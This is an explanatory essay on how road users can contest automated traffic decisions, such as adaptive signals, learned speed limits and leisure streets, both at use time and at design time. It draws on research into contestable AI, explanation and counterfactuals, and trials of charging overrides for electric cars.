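# Contesting automated road decisions: how road users can override an AI system in use and shape its design

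## Automated road rules and the two times at which people can contest them

A dynamic road rule is one that a system can change by the hour or the day. In Barcelona, for example, some traffic lanes are priority bus lanes at peak hours, with 25 buses an hour, and between the peaks delivery vans may stop in them to unload. Digital screens show who has priority. According to CIVITAS's *Multi use lanes and night-time delivery*, an undated fact sheet from a European urban transport programme, the scheme covers 3.3 kilometres of lane and turns the equivalent of 44 on-street parking spaces into unloading bays.

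Barcelona's rule changes with the time of day. On other roads, software sets the rule from current traffic, and no person chooses the particular speed limit or red light that a driver or pedestrian meets. Contesting such a decision means disputing it in a way that the system, or the people who run it, must answer. A person might briefly override the decision, ask an official to reconsider it, or help redesign the system that made it. These options exist separately, in traffic lights, cars, enforcement offices and participation projects. No city runs a process that combines them all, and the only full version is a speculative design made for Amsterdam in 2022.

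### Automated decisions on the road

Software sets the speed limits on part of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Since 8 March 2024, 67 controllers have governed 17 miles of the highway, each setting a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour every 30 seconds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the controllers made about 35 million decisions in six months. Each is an automated decision, meaning one that a computer system makes, or largely makes, without a person deciding the individual case.

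A controller on I-24 takes in the speed and density of traffic from nearby radar sensors, together with the limit that its neighbour further down the road intends to post. Nobody wrote the rule that turns those readings into a number on a sign. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and comes to favour the ones that earn a high score. They defined the score as

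r = w_a·r_a + w_s·r_s + w_m·r_m

The first term penalises a high limit in congested traffic, the second rewards slowing traffic smoothly before the back of a queue, and the third rewards a high limit when the road is clear enough. The weights w_a, w_s and w_m set how much each term counts. Preliminary data show a crash rate 26% lower than before, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

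Traffic lights are the more familiar example. Conventional lights run on daily schedules that engineers program in advance. Adaptive signal control continuously recalculates the timings from detected traffic. The Federal Highway Administration's *Adaptive Signal Control Technology* presents it as a remedy for delays caused by poor timing. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* describes a repeating cycle of gathering live traffic data, assessing performance, and adjusting the lights.

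Older traffic lights in the Netherlands detect vehicles through sensors such as loops in the road surface. Newer ones also receive information from apps about the amount and type of traffic approaching, so they can set the length of a green light before the traffic arrives. This account comes from *Intelligent Traffic Control Installation (iVRI) at traffic lights*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the public list of algorithms that Dutch government bodies use. The province of South Holland runs such lights, and its *Algoritme intelligente verkeersregel installatie* states that the algorithm decides independently in real time, with no "human in the loop".

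The operator is the person or body that runs a system and has authority over its decisions, in this case the province. An affected road user is anyone whose use of a street changes because of an automated decision. This includes the cyclist waiting at the light and the resident three streets away who can no longer park outside the house because the lane has become a bus lane for the evening. An operator can alter the settings, switch the system off or replace it, while most affected road users can do none of these things and may not know that software made the decision.

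### Use time and design time

A system is contestable if people can dispute its decisions or its design and it is obliged to respond. A driver who speeds past a 40 sign escapes the rule for a moment but does not contest it, because nobody is obliged to answer that driver. Zhang and colleagues expected many drivers on I-24 to ignore the posted limits, and trained their controllers on a simulated road where only 5% of drivers complied.

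People can contest a system during use time, when it is running and making decisions about them, or during design time, when its goals, rules and software are still open to choice, whether for a first version or a revision. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on Almada (2019) for this distinction. Almada argued that people need a way to intervene both after an individual decision and while developers are choosing the data and models that will represent those people.

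Suppose a commuter on I-24 complains about a speed limit of 40 mph on an empty road. The complaint is about one decision, and posting a higher limit would settle it. Another commuter thinks the score used to train the controllers gives too much weight to keeping traffic moving and too little to safety. Changing tonight's sign would not address that objection. Someone would have to choose new weights and train the controllers again.

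Neither use-time nor design-time contestation can replace the other. At use time, a decision has usually had some effect before anyone disputes it, and disputes tend to be handled one by one even when a whole neighbourhood has the same grievance. Design-time participation can prevent a bad rule from reaching the street, but developers and participants cannot foresee every situation, and a driver whose van is stuck behind a barrier needs an answer right away.

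Researchers also disagree about how much a person has to do to contest a decision. A 2017 paper by Hirsch and others, which Alfrink and colleagues discuss, describes contestability as humans challenging machine predictions, which is broad enough to include pressing a button. Sarra, writing in 2020, required an argument about the substance of the decision, an explanation to argue against, and an exchange with a human who can reply. By Sarra's standard, a pedestrian who gets a longer green light by pressing a button has not contested anything. The broader definition suits roads better because there is seldom time to argue at a junction. But Sarra's concern still applies wherever an override helps people and the operator never learns why they needed it.

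### Five features of a contestable system

Alfrink and colleagues wanted to turn the general ideal into something that designers could build. Their framework has five features:

- Built-in safeguards limit what the system can do on its own. Developers may write in formal constraints, or run decisions past a second automated system outside the organisation and flag any disagreement for a person.
- Interactive controls let someone correct or override a decision directly, or add local information that the system lacked.
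- Explanations give an account of how or why the system reached a decision, including the organisational and legal setting as well as the computation. Alfrink and colleagues also call for a justification, which is an account of why the decision is a good one, judged by a norm outside the system.
- Intervention requests let people, or third parties acting for them, ask for human review: reconsideration of a decision, after the system has made it, by a person with the power to change it.
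- Tools for scrutiny concern the system as a whole. They include documentation, performance figures and a traceable link from the stated goals down to the code.

Six development practices accompany the features, among them impact assessment before a project starts and continued monitoring after launch.

Some automated road systems already have safeguards. When signs warn of slowing traffic, the American manual on traffic signs allows the speed limit to fall by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next, so the signs can show 70, 60, 50 but not 70, 50, 30. Zhang and colleagues therefore remove any choice that would break this rule before a controller can select it. Further safety guards replace the controllers' decisions when they conflict with other requirements, and the learned decisions take effect up to 98% of the time. In the Netherlands, according to the Algorithm Register,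 a separate safety algorithm can cut off the one controlling the traffic lights. In both countries, one piece of software overrules another, which protects road users but gives them no say.

Other features exist only in a limited form. The Algorithm Register entry for South Holland's traffic lights, which classes them as a high-risk AI system, gives an email address for questions and directs objections to the operator's legal department. The entry is a modest tool for scrutiny. People can request intervention through the legal department, but a cyclist could not realistically do so while waiting at a red light.

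Alfrink and colleagues based the framework on a literature review. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for journal articles and conference papers from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned design, some form of AI, and contestation or a related word such as dispute or disagreement. They screened the results by hand, partly to remove papers where "contest" meant a competition, and found more by checking which works these papers cited and which later works cited them. From the nineteen sources that remained, they collected passages on properties that would help people contest a system, grouped similar passages, and arranged the groups into the framework's features and practices. The five features therefore record what scholars had recommended. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of the sources were not based on tested interventions, and they left validation of the framework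 to later work.

Interactive controls matter most to someone who wants to override a road decision, but they have weaker support than intervention requests. Alfrink and colleagues count only five of the nineteen sources as bearing on interactive controls, compared with fourteen on intervention requests. The framework also intends these controls primarily for "human controllers", the people on the operator's side who supervise the system, with access for the public only in some cases. Alfrink's one-page summary of *Contestable AI by Design* (2022) keeps some of this division. Human controllers use interactive controls to "correct or override" decisions, while decision subjects, the people whom a decision affects, use them along with the other features to "contest" it. A button on a lamp post that lets a passer-by suspend a road rule would go beyond the framework's usual case.

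A further difficulty is that Alfrink and colleagues assume settings where human intervention is not very urgent, and say that the framework probably does not cover shared control of self-driving vehicles. Their assumption holds well enough for a rule that opens a street to children for an afternoon, but poorly for a green phase lasting a few seconds.

### Code the Streets

The attempt to combine these pieces on an actual street plan grew out of Code the Streets, a European project that ran from January to December 2021. Its partners included the cities of Amsterdam, Helsinki and Budapest, Delft University of Technology, the navigation company TomTom and the carmaker Daimler. According to the AMS Institute's *Code the Streets*, Amsterdam gave the navigation providers information about school zones, environmental zones and vulnerable infrastructure such as old bridges. The providers then offered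 drivers a "social route" that avoided these places alongside the standard route, and drivers could choose either.

A second pilot took place in Helsinki. According to Forum Virium Helsinki, a project partner, the team studied which messages influenced drivers and added air quality as a reason for a suggestion. Reportedly, 40% of people chose to avoid the school areas. In the summary of de Ruysch's talk, *Code the Streets*, this figure appears as the share of school zones that were safer, but the share of people who avoided school areas does not show how many zones were safer.

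None of this changed a road rule. The city's longer-term idea was to change rules dynamically and communicate them to the different users of public space, according to Leermakers (2022) in *Code the Streets*, a presentation for the City of Amsterdam. The city next planned to test speed adaptation for e-bikes. By March 2024, Amsterdam had successfully tested a system that can remotely limit e-bikes' speed near schools, accident black spots and roadworks (*Amsterdam to remotely control speed of e-bikes*, The Irish Times, 2024).

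Fabian Geiser's master's thesis at Delft, *Reimagining the smart allocation of road space in Amsterdam for fairness* (2022), is about the long-term idea. It divides the idea into four layers: a citywide digital infrastructure that can enforce changing rules, the rules themselves, the interfaces through which people encounter them, and the resulting behaviour. The same street might serve delivery vans in the morning and a residents' barbecue in the evening. Kars Alfrink, the lead author of the 2022 framework, mentored Geiser, so the thesis applies the thinking behind that framework and does not independently confirm it.

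Geiser thought it impossible to build the value-neutral system the project team had hoped for, into which the city could plug whatever values prevailed at the time. Decisions about whether a system gives reasons for its rules, and whose views shape it, favour some values over others before the city adds its own. For example, the I-24 controllers' score has terms for congestion, safety and mobility but none for the quiet of nearby houses, so no setting of the three weights can make the controllers optimise for quiet. Geiser concluded that no system could be perfectly fair to everyone in a city, and that the realistic aim was to keep adapting the system, with the people it affects taking part.

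### Geiser's map, level by level

The result was a system map, drawn as a poster to help the city's team discuss how the public could participate in such a system. It is a work of speculative design, which uses imagined objects and scenarios to provoke discussion about possible futures. Geiser reduced the map from four levels to three after the city's team found an earlier version confusing.

At the level of participatory system development, people choose values, decide what each one means for the streets in question, and turn them into requirements. Some requirements guide the next version of the traffic management system, which participants may help to design and train. The rest guide the participatory process itself. They set out who takes part, what they can influence, at which stage and by what method. Geiser regarded this process as open to contest too, along with the system's decisions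 and design, because an unfair way of choosing participants would carry over into every rule that followed. The map therefore includes monitoring the process for bias.

During use, sensors collect data and an AI system sets the rules for each street. If road users contest a rule, the system may change it temporarily.

At the street level, an interface shows people the current rules, the explanations and justifications for them, and the opportunities to intervene. People can then do nothing, use a controller to override a rule temporarily, or sign up to help develop the system. Signing up leads back to the level of participatory development, so the map forms a loop. Geiser cites the design researcher Giaccardi, who argued in 2020 that AI is so malleable that the clear distinction between design time and use time dissolves. On the map, one version of the system makes decisions while people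 work on the next.

### A sunny afternoon

Geiser's final poster includes a worked example in twelve steps. It starts well before the afternoon it centres on, with participants deciding that liveability and inclusivity have become more important. From liveability they derive a requirement to give more road space to leisure, and from inclusivity a requirement that children should have a say in the system's values. System experts and participants then update the traffic system to meet the leisure requirement. Children at the neighbourhood school also start to take part in the participatory process, through events held there.

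The updated system collects weather data to determine when people could reasonably use the roads for leisure. On a sunny afternoon, it opens several streets for this. People put out garden chairs in one street and hold a party in another, and children play football in a third. The interfaces on each street show the new rule with an explanation (it lasts from 4pm to 9pm) and a justification (participants had successfully argued for using the roads this way). They also show that road users can request a temporary change through the controller and that anyone affected can join monthly meetings on the system's development.

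Most people enjoy the afternoon and have no reason to intervene, but a group of contractors need a street that is now closed to them. They drove their van into the neighbourhood earlier in the day for a construction job. They use the controller to request a temporary rule change for that street, the request succeeds, and they drive out.

The party is disturbing a couple with a newborn baby. The couple believe that roads should never be used for such noisy activities, and they sign up to help develop the system.

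The contractors and the couple show why both times are necessary. The contractors don't object to leisure streets but need a single exception, just long enough to drive away, so a seat at a monthly meeting would be useless to them. The couple object to the policy itself, and an exception for one evening wouldn't change it.

Yet the example makes the design look slightly better than it is. The baby cannot sleep now, and the couple's remedy is a meeting that may be weeks away. They might well want to use the controller tonight and attend the meeting later. If they could end the party by pressing a button, the partygoers would presumably want a button too, and the map has no rule for settling that conflict. The map also has no step in which an official reconsiders a disputed rule afterwards, although the literature behind the 2022 framework discusses this kind of human review far more often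 than direct control.

Nobody has built or deployed this system, and the controller is its least developed part. The poster leaves it undefined, with a note that readers can imagine something like a few buttons with limited options. In the thesis, Geiser left this open so that the people taking part in the process could decide what the control looked like and what it could do. But this omits most of what an engineer or a resident would want to know. In the general description, road users override a rule, whereas in the example the contractors request an override, which the system or its operator could refuse. The example does not specify who or what granted the request, on what grounds, how long the exception lasted, or how people sitting in the road would learn that a van was coming.

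## What the interface must show about a rule, its reasons and the ways to object

People in a street can dispute a rule only if they know what it is and where to take their complaint. The street interface on Geiser's map therefore conveys the current rule, an explanation, a justification, and the interventions open to road users. The road sign Geiser built for an exhibition showed only the rule. It was a plain blue panel with an icon in the middle, and an icon of a lounger under a parasol meant that people could use the road to relax.

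### A sign for the leisure street

A sign covering all four might read like this. The closing time, the button and the monthly meetings come from Geiser's example of a sunny afternoon, and the other details are fictional.

> LEISURE STREET until 9pm today. No motor vehicles.  
> Why today? The city's 3pm forecast was dry and 23°C. The traffic computer opens this street for leisure on dry days above 20°C. No official checks each decision.  
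> Why do we have leisure streets? Residents asked for more room to play and meet. The city agreed because it wants streets that are good to live in.  
> You can press the button to ask for a vehicle to pass. To query today's decision, you can call the traffic department and quote 0417. To change the policy, you can come to the meeting on the first Monday of the month.

The contractors in the example learn from the first line that the rule applies to their van and lasts until nine, so they know what they need an exception from. A clear statement of the rule can also expose bad drafting. For example, someone on a mobility scooter might well ask whether the scooter counts as a motor vehicle.

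"Why now?" explains how the system reached the rule. Geiser's example explained only that the rule ran from 4pm to 9pm, which is part of the rule itself. Someone who knows that a dry forecast triggered the rule can object that it is pouring. The sentence about officials is included because people may not notice that the system is automated at all. Four of the seven people who tested Geiser's exhibition did not.

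Administrative law has an older model for this part of the sign. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes the "statement of reasons" that people entitled to appeal against an official decision can request. It should contain the findings on the material facts, the evidence for those findings, and the reasons for the decision. In two sentences, the sample sign gives the weather (dry and 23°C) as the finding, the city's forecast as the evidence, and the 20-degree rule as the reason.

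The answer to "Why at all?" is the policy's justification. The couple with the newborn baby could dispute it on its own terms, because a street where a baby cannot sleep is not obviously a good place to live. A nurse who works evenings might object that the residents who asked for the policy were the ones free to attend the meetings.

The last part of the sign shows people who can deal with each objection. When Geiser showed the map to Amsterdam's Code the Streets team, one member singled out this element because people often do not know how to influence a decision and could learn how in the street. The map's terms "interactive control element" and "grounds for intervention at design time" puzzled the team until Geiser gave practical examples. The sample sign instead uses "press the button" and "come to the meeting". It also gives a number for querying a decision after the event.

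### A correct explanation of a bad decision

Suppose that the signal at a crossing outside a school minimises the total delay to vehicles. Twelve cars are approaching, with one person in each, and thirty children are waiting to cross. Stopping the cars now would delay each of them by 20 seconds, a total of 240 vehicle-seconds. Keeping the children waiting for another 20 seconds adds nothing to this total, because it includes only vehicles, so the cars keep their green light.

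The operator could publish every sensor reading and every step of this calculation, and a parent who wants to object would have no error to point to. But if the system counted people, its results would show that the children lose 600 seconds to save the drivers 240. The parent's objection is that a child's time should count too, and that norm comes from outside the system. The operator may have a justification, perhaps that a queue here would block the route to a hospital, and the parent could then argue about whether it was a good one.

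In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires "transparency of rationale" as well as transparency of the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that understanding why a decision is correct supports contestability better than openness about an algorithm's inner workings.

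On a road, that ranking depends on the complaint. The parent at the crossing does not need to know how the system works, but someone standing in the rain beside a sign that announces a sunny afternoon does, because the policy may be sound even though the forecast is wrong.

Requiring a justification also guards against the "self-production of norms", an argument Alfrink and colleagues take from the literature. If the only account of a decision describes what the system does, the system's usual behaviour can become the standard for judging it. For example, when a signal has favoured cars for ten years, a long wait on foot looks normal.

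### Contesting a decision by appeal to a norm

The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer turned this idea into a formal framework in 2021. In their account, people contest a decision by appealing to norms and justifications, so they do not have to find a fault in the software. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the resulting model, Algocate, as an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision.

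Under this approach, the couple in the leisure street case might cite a norm, that residents should be able to sleep at home, and a fact that brings the decision under it, such as the noise level at their window at 8pm. The operator might reply with the norm that warm, dry afternoons are for leisure, and cite the weather that day. Each side would then have connected the decision to a standard outside the system, and a third person could compare the two arguments without knowing anything about the software.

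Comparing the arguments is the difficult step. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but the technical framework is hard to put into practice, because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. Amsterdam would have to decide in advance whether sleep outranks play at 8pm, whether it also does at 6pm, and whether one baby is enough to give sleep priority. To write all this down, the city would first have to settle most of its conflicts.

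Formal logic can prove that a program complies with a norm only if someone can specify the program's behaviour unambiguously. Henin and Le Métayer, as Alfrink and colleagues report them, hold that such a specification is impossible for machine learning and that statistics give a better test of these systems. For example, nobody could prove that the speed controllers on Interstate 24 comply with a norm of fairness between lanes, but an auditor could count how often they depart from it.

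The approach requires much less when it is used to organise an argument between people. The operator has to publish its norms, and someone has to answer when a resident invokes one. Alfrink and colleagues recommend that developers draw out and specify the norms beforehand, and that it should be possible to check individual decisions against them.

### Whether counterfactuals help people object or only comply

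A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed a decision. In the usual example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A street version might be "If the forecast had been 19°C, vehicles could have used this road." Such explanations are short and easy to grasp. Software can produce them by searching for a slightly altered input that leads to a different output, so nobody has to interpret the model. Wachter and others, whose 2017 paper made the method popular, hoped it would help people contest decisions.

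Most later work has instead used it for what researchers call recourse, where a person accepts the decision as sound and changes something to get a better one next time. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have secured an interview can look for one. Telling the contractors "You could have driven out before 4pm" is also recourse. It may help them on their next job, but it assumes that the street should have closed.

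Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask when a counterfactual can support a demand to revoke a decision. They define contestability more narrowly than Alfrink's framework does, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for that demand, and the evidence must be good enough to trigger a review. Some counterfactuals meet this standard. For example, an applicant who learns that the same application would have succeeded from a white candidate has grounds for complaint from that fact alone.

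But the applicant may never see that sentence. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. Those that help with recourse concern things people can change, such as work experience, while those that reveal discrimination usually concern things they can't, such as race or age. An operator with something to hide can show only the harmless ones, a practice known as explanation hacking.

It is also hard to show all of them. Huang and Grote describe a model that would reject an applicant who was white or a man, but accept one who was both. Testing each feature alone would miss this. If each of n suspect features has one alternative value, there are 2^n − 1 combinations to check, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

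A counterfactual is sometimes an indirect way to reveal an error. In another of their cases, a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is wrong. A counterfactual about her debt-to-income ratio would alert her, but only if the system happened to generate it. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be quicker. The sample sign does this by printing the forecast.

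Freiesleben and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion by a formal route. Suppose that a more elaborate leisure system predicts whether people will actually use the street, and opens it when the probability is above a threshold τ, say 60%. The system has recorded data x̃ and a model p̂ that turns them into a probability. Its actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where 1 means that the street opens for leisure. The decision that the operator's own threshold calls for depends on the correct data x and the true probability p:

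d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A counterfactual can help someone challenge a decision by showing them a similar case with the opposite result, such as a street that stayed open to vans although it was only a fraction of a degree cooler than the one that was closed. If both cases deserve the same decision, the system has made a mistake in one of them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can establish an error somewhere near the disputed case, but they also give a counterexample to show that the disputed decision itself may be correct. Similar cases also don't always deserve the same decision. A lender, for example, may rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently.

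They then look for evidence that would oblige an operator to reverse a decision by its own standards, and find three kinds:

- Equally good models may disagree. Suppose developers could have trained ten models with the same claim to accuracy, of which six would open the street and four would not. If opening it is right, four models are wrong, and if it is not, six are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this street. The argument assumes that the data are correct and that nobody has a good reason to prefer the model in use.
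- The data may be wrong. Someone who proves that the correct figure would have reversed the decision has a strong case, because the operator could resist it only by doubting its own model.
- The system may have ignored something that overrides its data. A student accused of cheating can produce early drafts. Residents might know that the whole street is going to a wedding across town and that nobody will be there to use the road.

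None of this helps the couple with the baby, because the forecast was right, the models might all agree, and people did use the street. The couple's complaint has to be about norms. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold operators to their own standards and leave aside whether those standards are good. Huang and Grote allow the objection that a decision rests on something that ought not to count, but they treat whether using a system is justified at all as a separate question.

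Both papers recommend letting people put their own questions to the model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information. They would also provide case workers to help people choose what to ask. Such questioning could work on a web page or in the office that takes calls about decision 0417, but it is hard to imagine at a lamp post. A counterfactual on the sign itself would add little as long as the rule is simple, since anyone who reads that the street opens above 20°C can work out what would have happened at 19°C.

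### The transparent charge point

In *Tensions in transparent urban AI*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) used a charge point for electric cars to study whether people want any of this information while they are busy with something else. Amsterdam had 2,503 charging stations in July 2021. At the time of the study, 452 of them belonged to Flexpower, a system that charges cars faster when solar energy is available and slower when demand on the grid peaks. A driver may therefore come back to a car with less charge than expected and not know why.

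The design agency The Incredible Machine worked with the city, the charging institute ElaadNL and the AMS Institute to develop an interface that explains these decisions. The prototype was a full-size cardboard replica of an Amsterdam charge point with a 12.9-inch tablet on top. It could not charge a car. A researcher used a hidden remote control to advance the screens as the driver swiped a card or plugged in the cable.

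The screens listed the rules that governed charging speed, with the current state of each, and showed during charging how each rule affected the speed. One rule gave priority to shared cars. At the end, a screen designed like a till receipt showed the total energy delivered and any rules that had changed while the driver was away, with a code for downloading a copy. The first version displayed extra text for every rule and measured speed in amperes, while the second showed the text only after a tap and used kilowatts.

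The researchers set up the prototype at a fast-charging site in the centre of the country and invited drivers who stopped there to try it. Nine drivers, seven men and two women, took part over two days. The researchers told them only that the charge point adjusted its charging speed based on several factors, asked them to think aloud while charging their cars, and interviewed them afterwards. They also analysed the project's documents to find out what the experts wanted from transparency, and sorted both sets of material into themes.

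The experts expected truthful information to make the automated decisions visible, so that drivers could judge whether the system was fair. They also hoped this would help the public accept smart charging. They agreed on a "positive tone of voice" with "no algorithmic doom scenarios".

Most drivers were indifferent to the automation. "I take it the way it is," said one. They accepted a system that protected the grid or used solar power, but priority for shared cars troubled them. None of the nine drove a shared car. An Amsterdam resident described racing around the city for a free charge point and then being "punished" with a slower charge, and feared that politicians would take the policy further. Others wondered who decided what counted as a shared car, and what would happen to shared cars from outside the city.

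Participants found the information itself a burden. Most began in the wrong order because they had not read the instructions, and several said there was too much on the screen. Amperes meant little to them. One driver wanted to know how full the battery was and how long it would take to reach 100%. Another was curious about how the system worked, but would rather find out afterwards than on the way to the shops.

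Many also thought the rules were options they could choose from. They expected to choose a cheaper or faster charge, and one liked the idea of doing a good deed by letting a shared car go first. When it became clear that they could not change anything, a driver asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" If they disliked a decision, most would look for another charge point, and one would complain on Twitter. Nobody thought of using the receipt, although the designers had included it for people to act on. In TU Delft's *Give people control over AI systems that impact their lives*, Alfrink recalls that people "were not impressed because there was no opportunity to change anything".

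Alfrink advised on the design and then led its evaluation, which could have biased the result in the design's favor, but the result was not flattering. The sample is a greater weakness. The study involved nine drivers at a fast-charging site, most of them highly educated. Such a sample can reveal a problem but not how common it is. The interface was also meant for slower charge points in the city, where drivers said less was at stake. The study did not include people who lose a parking space to a charge point.

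Neither version gave people a control to use, so the study could not test whether they would welcome the information if they could act on it. Alfrink and colleagues think the reactions might have been quite different with one, but they also consider that more openness might have made overwhelmed drivers more anxious.

### How much to show

The sign should give more than the rule. The drivers could object to shared-car priority only because the screen had shown it to them. A charge point that showed only clear instructions and a battery percentage would have been more pleasant to use, but it would have hidden the one political choice that the participants cared about.

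Earlier experiments give some support to fuller displays. In a 2013 study by Kulesza and others, which Alfrink and colleagues review, people found the more complete explanations the most beneficial and least burdensome, as long as they could adjust the system. In a 2016 study by Kizilcec, however, too much information eroded people's trust. Trust is still a poor measure of a sign meant to help people object, because a driver who discovers an unfair rule ought to trust the system less. Some evidence also suggests that explanations can raise trust even when they are untruthful.

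The law also does not settle how much the interface must show. Scholars dispute whether European law includes a right to an explanation, and according to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), the relevant texts contain no guidelines for turning their provisions into concrete system requirements.

Alfrink and colleagues suggest giving priority to the information people need for the task in hand, and offering explanations when someone asks or seems likely to need them. On the leisure street, the rule and the button would be large, with the reasons in smaller type or on a web page. When the system refuses a request, it should give the reason at once, because the contractors will want to know. But people who don't ask for a reason won't discover that it was a bad one, so some residents or journalists need access to the full record.

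### What a street display can carry

The sample sign has about 100 words. Someone who reads four words a second needs 25 seconds, which is fine for a resident who has time to stop. A car at 30 km/h covers more than eight metres a second, so if its driver can read the sign from 40 metres away, they have less than five seconds to do so, and they should be watching the road. Drivers therefore see only an icon and perhaps a time.

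The leisure rule stays the same for five hours, but Interstate 24 has a new limit every 30 seconds, and no driver could read a reason for each one. Someone complaining in the evening also needs to know what the sign showed that afternoon. Alfrink and colleagues recommend that operators record the inputs, the decision rules and the state of the model at the time of each decision. People could use the number on the sample sign to find that record, and the charge point's receipt would give them their own copy.

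There may be even less time at a traffic light. A countdown display shows only the seconds left until green. This helps pedestrians decide whether to wait and gives them grounds to complain that the wait is too long, but it doesn't show who got priority or why. Under adaptive signal control, the number can also change, because the system may recalculate before it reaches zero. A short message such as "tram coming" would sometimes be more useful, because a pedestrian who can see that there is no tram would know the system had made an error.

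A notice about cameras or sensors in a public place that names the technology, its purpose and the body responsible tells people where to write, but it does not identify a decision to contest. The Dutch Algorithm Register has the same gap. A code on a signal pole could take cyclists to the entry for South Holland's traffic lights, but they would still need the time and place of the red light they want to dispute, and an official with the power to act on their objection.

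Language barriers and disabilities also limit what the display can do. A parasol can tell a tourist, and probably a small child who cannot read, what the street is for, but no icon can convey that residents asked for the policy and the city agreed. A web page can offer translations, but only to people who have a phone with them and know how to scan a code. Blind pedestrians need speech or something to touch, but a loudspeaker announcing the rules all evening would disturb the couple with the baby. Wheelchair users must be able to reach the button. Some of these functions could move to a phone already set up for its owner's needs, as with PedPal, an app that lets pedestrians with disabilities communicate with traffic signals.

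## How people decide whether to intervene

In Geiser's map, someone on the leisure street can accept the rule, ask to override it now, or try to change the system that made it. The map does not cover how people decide between these options. The closest measurements come from home charging of electric cars, where energy companies now control when many cars charge and some drivers can override that control.

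### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration, and real people do not work through it at a lamp post. A person overrides a rule when

p·B > E + R

Here p is the chance of success as the person sees it, B is the benefit if the override works, E is the effort of asking, and R is the expected cost of anything that might go wrong, such as an argument with the neighbours. Seeking redesign pays when

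q·n·B > D

where q is the chance that taking part will get the rule changed, n is the number of times the problem would otherwise recur after that, and D is the cost of taking part. Accepting the rule costs nothing beyond the nuisance itself, so people accept when neither condition holds.

Suppose a contractor wants to drive out of a closed street once, and a party keeps a resident awake for an hour every week. The numbers below are invented, and the losses and gains are in minutes.

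| | Contractor | Resident |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit each time (B) | 240 | 60 |
| Perceived chance that an override succeeds (p) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Effort (E) | 2 | 2 |
| Risk (R) | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting the rule changed (q) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Future occurrences (n) | 0 | 20 |
| Cost of taking part (D) | 180 | 180 |

The contractor presses the button because spending 12 minutes brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 240 = 192 minutes. Pressing it would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 5%. The meetings have no value for someone who will not be back.

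The resident doubts that the system will end a party for one household. Pressing the button would gain the resident an expected 12 minutes of sleep but lose 17, so the resident doesn't press it. Going to the meetings would gain 0.25 × 20 × 60 = 300 minutes and lose 180, so going is worthwhile. It would not be if the parties were due to stop within 12 weeks of any rule change.

Now suppose the button nearly always works, and p rises to 0.9. Pressing it gains the resident 54 − 17 = 37 minutes each week, which leaves a weekly loss of 23. Changing the rule would save only those 23 minutes, so the meetings are worth 0.25 × 20 × 23 = 115 minutes, less than the time they require. The resident therefore presses the button every Friday and never goes to a meeting. An override that works well can thus keep the operator from learning that a rule is bad, unless the operator notices that the same household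 keeps asking for the same exception.

Two people with the same grievance may also act differently because acting is harder for one of them. It is harder for a nurse on evening shifts to attend a meeting, and for a wheelchair user to reach a badly placed button.

The model assumes that people know about the button and stop to consider it, that they care only about their own time, and that they value control only when they use it. The evidence from electric cars casts doubt on all three assumptions, and the factors they leave out could matter more than the model's arithmetic.

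### The Dutch override button

The most direct test is a year-long Dutch trial in which 138 households let a company slow their home chargers to protect the electricity grid. *Exploring electric vehicles owner's preferences and experiences with controlled charging* (Gardien, Refa and Tamis, 2020) describes two versions. In one, the chargers slowed between 17:00 and 22:00 every day. In the other, their speed followed a forecast of the grid's spare capacity, so they could also slow at other times. Everyone had a button in an app that restored normal speed immediately. The override ended automatically after 12 hours, although the paper elsewhere gives a maximum of 24.

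Half of the households also had a financial reason not to press the button. They started with €50 and could override twice a month for free, but lost €1 for each further override that month.

Of the 89 people who answered the final survey, 56 (63%) said they had not used the override during the trial. Another 14, at least 42% of those who did use it, had done so out of curiosity or to test it. A few pressed it by mistake, to check their settings, or because of technical trouble. Some also used it as the designers had intended. 14% of respondents said the scheme had sometimes left their car insufficiently charged, and most of them reported using the override when this happened. These figures rely on people's recollections and count people rather than presses, so a household that overrode once counts the same as one that did so every week.

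Under the model, a tighter limit on charging should have led to more overrides, because drivers had more to gain from lifting it. The researchers varied the limit during the year and found no significant correlation between the limit and overrides. But the benefit of an override depends on whether the car will be ready in time, and slower charging often doesn't change that. The cars stayed connected for 9.7 hours on average, usually overnight, and more than half of the respondents began charging after the evening peak anyway. Every charger also kept a guaranteed minimum current of 6 amperes, because cars stop charging below that level, and this minimum restricted how much a tighter limit could affect drivers.

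A separate pilot supports this explanation. In *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021), drivers could opt in or out each time they charged, and those who needed the car quickly were more likely to opt out. The share of sessions in which drivers opted in rose steadily as slack (the time available beyond what charging requires) increased from zero to seven hours, then stayed at around 80% up to eighteen hours. Needing the car quickly therefore explains much of the opting out, but it does not explain why drivers with half a day to spare still opted out of about one session in five.

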